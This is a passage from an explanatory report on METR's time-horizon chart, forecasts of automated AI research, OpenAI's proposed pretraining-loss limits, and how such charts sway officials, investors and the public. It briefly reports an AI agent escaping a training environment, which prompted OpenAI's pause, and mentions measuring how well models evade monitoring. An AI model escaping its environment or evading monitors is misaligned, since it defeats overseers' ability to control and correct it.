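Uplift is closer to the outcome than a time horizon is, but harder to measure. Anthropic's staff surveys put it at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo and his co-authors corrected for an unusually strong model and got 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. METR's first developer trial is a reason to distrust programmers' reports of their own speed. Lifland and colleagues reply that a constant bias wouldn't affect the growth rate much, which is true if staff overestimate by about the same proportion each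 time.

Kokotajlo got similar dates from time horizons, uplift and company revenue, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the three co-authors gave median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. They were 90% confident that it would arrive by April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. They had the same charts and the same model, so the 40-year spread in the 90% dates reflects their judgments about everything that can't be settled from the charts.

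### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The next revision relied on evidence that most people couldn't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic had invited METR to review internal data and interview staff while the company prepared to sell shares to the public. METR accepts no payment for such work, though the companies give it free use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the investigation lasted just over eleven weeks, included about fifteen interviews, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff.

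METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI).

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
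| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would probably mean that 1.9 exaggerates the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR also guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this guess substantially uncertain.

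Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that its conclusions depended on missing evidence, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers can therefore check how METR reasoned from AECI, but not the material that persuaded METR most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, even though one of METR's central conclusions is that it saw none that would prevent further acceleration. He also concedes that the public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. In his view, the scores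 that rule this out belong to unreleased Anthropic models, which outsiders can't test.

METR's opinion is still evidence. METR has published results that pointed in opposite directions, such as the time-horizon chart and the developer slowdown, which suggests that it doesn't only look for acceleration. But the redacted pages probably wouldn't resolve the question. METR says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

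The investigation also revealed that careful wording had hidden one of Anthropic's estimates from the public. In August Anthropic had stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

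### The November revision

Five days after METR's assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts much earlier. The forecasters now focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

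The forecasters named METR's report as the single biggest influence, so the report comes close to passing the removal test. The same group had published later dates less than three months earlier, before it had the report.

Their argument starts from an estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's figures give about the same number, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. This is a bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which better assistants don't supply. Even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched this speedup and looked at when those futures reached the milestone. They also tried several simpler methods.

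| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgment, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Software speedup gained per point on ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

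The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several draw on figures from Anthropic, and the earliest date comes from runs in the tail of a model that had just failed. In a typical surviving run, AI already had the research judgment of a median human researcher in September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later. They openly acknowledge that the model failed but reached no firm conclusion about why.

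The speedup estimate is the weak point. If the figure for all developers, 1.4, is closer to the truth and AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, then AI contributed a speedup of 1.3. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so 1.3 would hardly have surprised him. Much of the revision therefore depends on whether Anthropic's own index measures the change correctly.

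AI might take over AI research in 2027 without causing an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces better models. Davidson updated strongly on the first link, because a moderate gain in ability had brought a large gain in useful work. He updated less on whether labour alone is enough, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could still appear later. He updated least on the last link. He considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable, but expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without one.

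Davidson argues that people who doubt that AI caused the recent speedup should conclude that progress has become easier for some other reason, which would also strengthen the loop. This argument holds only if the speedup is real, and someone who thinks the true figure is near 1.1, the bottom of METR's range, has little speedup to explain.

### How earlier forecasts have done

The 2025 extrapolations can be scored against METR's later measurements. This table starts from a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 and extends it at two rates.

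| Model and date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.6 hours | 3.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.8 hours | 6.5 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.8 hours | 9.8 hours | About 12 hours |
| Leading models, November 2026 | 12 hours | 51 hours | About a work week |

The slower, seven-month trend did well in 2025 and badly in 2026. The November measurement of 40 hours, a work week, is more than three times what it predicted, though the comparison in the last row is rough because the measurement comes from a new suite. A work month is 2.1 doublings away from 40 hours. AI would get there by about the middle of 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or by early 2028 if each takes seven, well before the 2030 date from the original trend.

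Forecasters who had expected faster growth were too early at first. In August 2025 Greenblatt recalled that he had found some arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling, and such progress might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported on the forum LessWrong that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A reader replied that this was strong evidence against AI 2027, whose accelerating curve reached four hours at 80% by the end of the year. The reader was right about that date, since even the 50% horizon of the best model METR had measured by then was under five hours.

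Then the errors changed direction. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the old trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 to allow for a faster recent trend, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March she expected over 100 hours, though she doubted that METR could build tasks to measure it. The November figure of about a work week is close to the top of her original range and well below her revised guess. She may have overcorrected, or the new suite may be harder.

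In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt also raised his estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* had described a possible return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026, but November's figures showed no sign of this.

AI 2027 has a mixed record. In August 2026, its authors judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace they had described. Three months later, they concluded that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. These findings could both be true, because the August comparison covers progress in general and the November one covers only how much AI speeds it up. But a scenario with many predictions lets supporters and critics choose which ones to score.

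### Naam's comparison with work inside companies

This record mostly tests whether models keep improving on benchmarks. In a November 2026 article, Ramez Naam asked whether the improvement carries over to work. He took OpenAI's data from a post about research inside the company, and Google's from the technical description of its Gemini 4 Argon model. By his calculation, the time horizons he extrapolated from METR's chart at 80% success were 33 and 41 times as long as the two companies' internal horizons, and those in AI 2027 were 111 and 114 times as long.

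He also puts an extrapolation of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These larger ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. If the smaller ratios use the same internal figures, the extrapolations behind them are only six or seven hours long.

According to Faisal, OpenAI acknowledges in its own data that models fall short on work that needs judgment. Naam responds to three objections in an addendum, and his figures help show how strong each one is.

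One objection is that Naam's extrapolations use time horizons converted from models' ECI scores, not measured by METR. Given the usual gap between 80% and 50% success, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, far above the work week that METR reported in November. The ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore probably inflated by a factor of about three or four. The smaller extrapolation for OpenAI, 6.6 hours, corresponds to a 50% horizon of 26 to 40 hours, close to METR's result, so the objection weakens the ratio of 33 much less.

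Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would be a poor guide to the best models. Naam has little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable figures, and he calls its redactions to METR's report irresponsible. But the ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's internal results with extrapolations matched to the models concerned, so a rival's lead can't explain them. A lead of that size is also unlikely, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take about 18 months even at the fast rate.

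The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Staff may ask a model for something nobody could do with the information it has, whereas METR tries to remove faulty tasks. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the model must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones (0.80 / 0.85). With the logistic curve METR uses and a slope of 0.6, this shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of five but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.5, so comparing 50% horizons would be fairer. If 20% of requests were impossible, the model would have to succeed on every other request to reach 80%.

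Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But four months is barely enough time for one doubling at the fast rate, and staff may have given the models harder work as they improved. A year of data would be much more informative.

METR and OpenAI may base task lengths on different people's working speeds, which could explain most of the remaining gap. METR uses the time a capable newcomer would need, and in its test on its own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI uses the time its own staff would need, a model with a 6.6-hour horizon on METR's scale would have a horizon of 22 to 79 minutes on OpenAI's. Allowing for 15% impossible requests would reduce that to between 4 and 16 minutes, a range that includes OpenAI's figure of 12. Naam's comparison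 may therefore do little to undermine METR's measurements, but it is strong evidence against forecasts that treat a newcomer's hours as equivalent to an experienced employee's.

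## Effects on governments, companies and investors

A minister who quotes METR's chart in a speech may have chosen the policy before seeing the chart. To show that the chart changed the decision, someone has to establish what the minister would have done without it. This is the removal test applied to an action instead of a belief, and it is harder to pass because a chart can raise a minister's confidence in a claim from 50% to 70% without changing anything the ministry does.

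Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use research, described seven meanings of "using" it in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). In one, a study settles a decision that officials have to make. In another, which Weiss called enlightenment and thought the most common, research slowly changes how officials see a problem, and they may never know which study influenced them. Officials also use research as ammunition for a position they already hold. Weiss saw nothing improper in that. She worried more about enlightenment, which she warned could become "endarkenment" because ideas that reach officials indirectly tend to arrive oversimplified.

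### Experiments on officials

Giving evidence to some officials and not to others is the clearest way to test whether it changes their decisions. *How Research Affects Policy*, by Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, reports experiments of this kind run with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities. In one, local policymakers were willing to pay to learn what studies had found, and they changed their beliefs after learning it. In another, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely than others to send such letters.

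That is good evidence that a finding can settle a policy choice. But a reminder letter is cheap, few people object to it, and a mayor who accepts the research knows exactly what to do. METR's chart doesn't imply a particular policy, so two governments that believe it equally could respond by subsidising data centres or by restricting them.

Officials may also misjudge how strong a finding is. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments, run with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, on policymakers, policy practitioners and researchers. Before seeing any results, policymakers had higher expectations of development programmes than the other two groups and were more certain of them, although they knew the programmes less well. When participants saw evaluation results, they changed their beliefs more in response to good news than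 bad, and the width of the confidence interval made relatively little difference. Vivalt's blog post about the work, *Variance neglect*, treats this limited response to the confidence interval as a separate bias.

An example shows what ignoring the interval can cost. Suppose an official expects a training scheme to raise employment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a study then finds a rise of 6. If the errors follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives the study this weight:

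weight = prior variance / (prior variance + study variance)

If the study's standard error is 1, its weight is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the official should expect a rise of 5.2 points. If the standard error is 4, the weight is 4 / (4 + 16), or 0.2, and the official should expect a rise of only 2.8 points. Someone who looked only at the study's estimate of 6 would expect the same rise in both cases.

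For METR's chart, this habit would do the most harm when an official compares individual models, because their intervals are very wide. The bias towards good news is harder to apply to the chart, because a long time horizon is good news for a minister who wants economic growth but bad news for one who fears losing control of AI.

Political views also affect how officials read numbers. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures on how well different suppliers of public services had performed. The politicians read the figures less accurately when the right answer conflicted with their views on public and private provision. The researchers had expected more evidence to weaken this effect, but it strengthened it. If the same is true of AI, a legislator who already distrusts claims of rapid progress might dismiss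 five charts as readily as one. But parties had no settled positions on AI for much of the period in which METR's chart became famous, so the bias may have been weaker for AI than for privatisation.

### Official reports and a vice-president's reading

METR's finding reached governments through the *International AI Safety Report*, the closest thing AI has to an official scientific assessment. According to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the second edition involved over 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report's findings were meant to inform discussions at the AI summit in India in February 2026.

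The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* describes how the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the trend. According to the article, the length of certain software engineering tasks that AI can do had been doubling every seven months, and if that continued, AI could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027. The article keeps two important caveats, the restriction to software and the "if", but doesn't mention that the hours are human working time or give the success rate.

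The projection of "several hours by 2027" is confusing without its success rate. Before the report came out, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at almost five hours at 50% success, so at that rate the projection had already come true. It makes more sense at 80% success, where horizons are much shorter. A delegate who read only the newspaper could have concluded that AI was a year or more behind where METR's chart put it.

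Bengio and colleagues also warned against treating the trend as certain. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, they thought progress up to 2030 could slow, plateau or accelerate. That is honest, but it covers every possibility, so it gives a government no reason to prefer one policy to another. The report's use of the chart fits what Weiss called enlightenment, because it presents AI to diplomats as something that improves at a measurable rate.

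The British government's AI testers, AISI, also published trend lines, in the first edition of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which aims to give governments, industry and the public a shared understanding. Its summary states that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months" but doesn't make clear what is doubling, and the example it gives is a success rate that rose from just over 10% to 50%. An official who read only the summary wouldn't know that eight months was AISI's estimate of the doubling time for the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete.

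AISI's later text is more careful, citing a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results as support for its own cybersecurity estimate. It notes that software engineering is a related but broader skill, and that such estimates rest on a small number of models. AISI's conclusion would hold without METR's number.

JD Vance, the American vice-president, is the clearest case of a senior politician engaging with this kind of evidence. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, and was worried about such things. Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

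Vance's answer to Douthat shows that *AI 2027* reached him within weeks and gave him a question to think about, but not that it changed a policy. In February, before the scenario came out, he told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and the administration's AI plan that July still put winning the race first. His answer also depended on a belief about China that no forecast of AI progress could settle.

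### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In January 2025 a single estimate of the cost of training an AI model appeared to move markets. It came from a table in the technical report for DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released the month before. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the hours of chip time used in training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for Nvidia's H800 chip.

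| Stage of training | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The report states that the total covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The total also doesn't measure what DeepSeek paid for its chips, since the company owned many of them. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

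Many news stories compared the $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek's training run with the billions that American companies were spending on AI, which set one training run against whole budgets. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a late-January essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a fairer comparison by putting the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $20–50 million, DeepSeek's run was about four to nine times cheaper, and some of that gap was the normal fall in costs over time. Amodei had a commercial interest in playing down a rival, but his figure, like DeepSeek's, is for training a single model.

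The stories also attached the number to the wrong model. R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on top of V3 and released on 20 January, caused the excitement, but the table doesn't include its extra training. DeepSeek later put the cost of that training at $294,000, which hardly affects the total, unlike the omitted costs of research and hardware.

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost about $590 billion in value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. The evidence linking this fall to DeepSeek is much stronger than the evidence linking that August's fall in technology shares to the NANDA report, because the drop was far larger and market reports that day overwhelmingly named DeepSeek as the cause. But DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure had been public for a month. R1's quality and its app's rise to the top of Apple's download chart were new,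 and they may have persuaded investors to take the figure seriously. Nobody can tell from the share price how far Nvidia would have fallen if DeepSeek had released R1 but never published a cost.

Nvidia regained about 9% the next day, and the companies that buy its chips kept spending. In early February, Alphabet announced plans to invest about $75 billion in 2025, and Amazon about $100 billion. Cheaper training doesn't have to reduce demand for chips, because companies may train larger models or serve more customers for the same money. Investors who sold had added their own assumption that demand would fall.

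Both sides of Washington's debate over export controls used the $5.6 million figure. Opponents of the controls argued that a cheap Chinese model proved they had failed, or had even forced DeepSeek to become more efficient. Amodei argued that controls now mattered more, since a company this capable would do even better with more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that access to advanced chips was a bigger problem than money. The government restricted sales of another Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. Since the figure could fit either side's case, it probably provided little evidence either way about whether controls work.

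### Pretraining loss as a speed limit

A chart would have a much more direct effect if a rule named it. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed something close to that in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI developers should compare their models by how well they predict text and base shared safety standards on the result.

Before a company trains a model to be a helpful assistant, it trains the model to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text. This is pretraining. The model gives each possible token a probability, and its *loss* is the average surprise at the tokens that really came next:

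loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and N is the number of tokens. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.9 gives a perplexity of 2.46, which means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between two and a half equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of 2.01.

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on text they hadn't trained on. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he didn't know what they would be. Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built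 on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

#### The bend in the curve

Within two days of Pachocki's post, METR had turned his data into a chart with a sharp bend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

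When models enter Pachocki's window depends almost entirely on whether they improve at the new rate or the old one. From a loss of 0.9 (a round figure close to GPT-4o's) in February 2026, a model needs to improve by 0.2 to reach 0.7. That takes about 15 months at the new rate, until the spring of 2027, and about nine years at the old rate.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw thinks the bend has a mundane explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this account, the company was catching up, and the steep part of the line will end once it has caught up. gw considers this the leading explanation and calls METR's main plot "clickbaity" because many people won't read past it.

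The explanation fits the shape of the data well. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also relays doubts about the measurement, because OpenAI acknowledges that its test text was small, and the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems caused the bend, but the philosopher Toby Ord worries that they did.

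OpenAI's loss breaks its trend, but other measures, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, don't. METR's researchers suggested in a note on 5 December that this could be because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) bases the reassuring conclusion in his title on OpenAI's chart. He is right about 2026, but the same chart shows that OpenAI's pretraining came close to a plateau before then.

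#### Whether a limit on loss would work

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them: loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, companies can change the measured loss through their choice of training and test format, and a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

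Kaplan's own examples make the first objection hard to dismiss. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable by 12 points. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning.

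A cap could still slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. A cap might therefore halve the pace at most. If growth in time horizons slowed in the same proportion, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become about seven months, the doubling time METR's chart first showed. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies, and a real cap would give them a reason to put much more effort into everything it didn't cover.

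Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose one system splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and its model's loss is 0.9 per token, for a total loss of 900. If another system splits the same passage into 1,300 tokens and its model predicts the passage equally well, its loss per token is 900 / 1,300, or 0.69. The second model would appear to be inside Pachocki's window and the first far outside it. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this if everyone used the same test text. At present each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes.

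The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan also wants several measures, including how well models evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. But METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying that speedup, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3. Loss is at least easy to calculate. It may be best used to trigger closer testing, where a false reading would lead to a few weeks of unnecessary work, rather than to decide whether a company may continue.

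No company has yet stopped because of the number. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI did pause the training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what it called a real competitive cost. An AI agent's escape from a training environment, rather than a chart, prompted that decision.

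### The chart and the stock market

New York Times journalist Kevin Roose makes the boldest claim about METR's influence, in an article reprinted by The Star. He writes that it "may be only a slight exaggeration" to say the time-horizon chart is holding up the global stock market. He describes Wall Street investors as obsessed with the chart, and companies as spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of continuing its rise. He also writes that chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments.

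Roose, who spent an afternoon at METR, is a good source on how much people talk about the chart. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher he quotes, agrees that it has reached far beyond Silicon Valley. But in the article, Roose doesn't name an investor who bought or sold because of the chart, or a company that changed its plans. He also doesn't identify the "some" who say it holds up the market.

The timing also counts against a strong version of the claim. Microsoft announced in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year, and later that month OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion over four years. METR published the chart in March. Companies were already betting that larger models would be more capable, and they could rely on their own test results and sales figures. Most of that spending would probably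 have gone ahead without the chart.

The chart could still matter to outside investors, who can't see a company's internal results. Daily share prices are a poor way to find out. Suppose Nvidia's price typically moves by 3% a day for other reasons, and a surprisingly good METR result raises it by 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about this many results:

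((1.96 + 0.84) × 3 / 1)² ≈ 71

METR's data covered 26 models when Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed it, and not all of them were surprises. Prices in the minutes after each announcement would be less noisy. Investment memos would be too, if funds released them, because a memo can show which options a fund was weighing before it saw the chart.

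## Effects on public beliefs, and whether corrections work

Researchers can't observe how the stock market would have moved on a given day without METR's chart, but they can show a chart to some people and not to others, then ask both groups what they believe. One widely reported experiment suggested that almost any chart persuades people. Aner Tal and Brian Wansink added a graph containing no new information to a description of a medicine, according to Cornell University's press release on Newswise, *Blinded by Non-Science*. In the results quoted on the blog Wash Park Prophet (2014), 96.6% of people who saw the graph believed the medicine reduced illness, compared with 67.7% of those who didn't see it. These percentages would fit groups of only 29 and 31 people.

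Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, failed to reproduce the finding in four replications with 623 people in total. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so. The chart seemed to help people judge how well the drug worked, though probably only slightly. Kosara and Haroz (2018), in *Skipping the Replication Crisis in Visualization*, write that the original study "appears to be deeply flawed" and note that other work by one of its authors was retracted. So if METR's chart persuades people, it is probably because of what they think it shows, not because charts look scientific.

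### Log scales

METR's chart has a log scale, which many people find hard to read. In April 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans a graph of US COVID-19 deaths on either a log or a linear scale (*The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). They asked participants in which of two weeks deaths had risen more, repeated the question for a made-up infection, and asked for a forecast one week ahead.

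| | Log scale | Linear scale |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, COVID-19 | 41% | 84% |
| Right answer, made-up infection | 10% | 92% |
| Average forecast of deaths (actual number: 54,256) | 71,250 | 63,429 |

The percentages for the made-up infection are calculated from the study's regression coefficients. A log scale shows multiples, so the curve can flatten even during the worst week so far. People who saw the log scale were about as confident in their answers as the others.

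A reader raised a good objection in a comment on the researchers' blog post, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020). All the questions concerned changes over a single week, which are easy to see on a linear scale. People might do better with a log scale if they were asked whether growth had slowed. The researchers agreed they couldn't rule this out.

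Debates about METR's chart are often about that question. A linear scale would mislead people in a different way. If time horizons double every seven months, the last seven months always fill half the height of a linear chart that starts at zero. Progress then seems to have sped up suddenly just before the chart was drawn, whether in 2023 or 2026. On a log scale covering 12 doublings, the same seven months fill a twelfth of the height.

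The evidence is less clear on whether the scale changes what people want governments to do. Romano and colleagues report that it does, but Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) found no effect among 2,500 Canadians in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*. People who saw a log chart, a linear chart or no chart supported confinement almost equally and had similar expectations about returning to work. Sevi and colleagues suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds or seen many such charts. Over half gave confinement the highest possible score, which also left little room for a chart to raise support.

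The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When Romano and colleagues simply compared their randomly assigned groups, the scale had no significant effect on support for closing businesses or for a tax to pay for masks, on the preferred reopening date, or on mask wearing. Effects appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including how well people had understood the chart. Because the scale also changed people's understanding, this adjustment can create differences that the scale didn't cause. But Ryan and Evers (2020), in *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, did find that people who saw log charts considered COVID-19 less dangerous and supported fewer measures against it. The evidence that log scales confuse people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they change policy views.

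### Sound charts, faulty reasoning

People can also read a chart correctly and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter posts with charts about COVID-19. According to a summary from the University of Utah (2023), they judged that 84% of the posts interpreting a chart were misleading. Only 11% of the misleading posts had charts that broke common design rules, for example by cutting off an axis, and fewer than 1% of the charts had tricked the person posting them. Lisnic and colleagues found that in 55% of posts, people had taken screenshots of charts from reputable sources and misinterpreted them.

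The 84% figure comes from posts about a heated political subject, so it can't be applied directly to AI. But the reasoning errors that Lisnic and colleagues list also appear in arguments about METR's chart. One is setting an arbitrary threshold, such as deciding that an AI with a one-month horizon can replace an employee. Another is misunderstanding statistical nuance, such as assuming that an AI with a 50% chance of success is reliable. A better-drawn chart wouldn't prevent either error unless it also ruled out the faulty interpretation.

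Other users do notice some of these mistakes. A later study, *‘Yeah, this graph doesn't show that’* (Lisnic, Lex and Kogan, 2024), found that misleading posts attracted more replies pointing out fallacies and caveats than accurate posts did. These replies help only people who open the discussion, and a screenshot of the original post doesn't include them.

### Experiments on beliefs about AI

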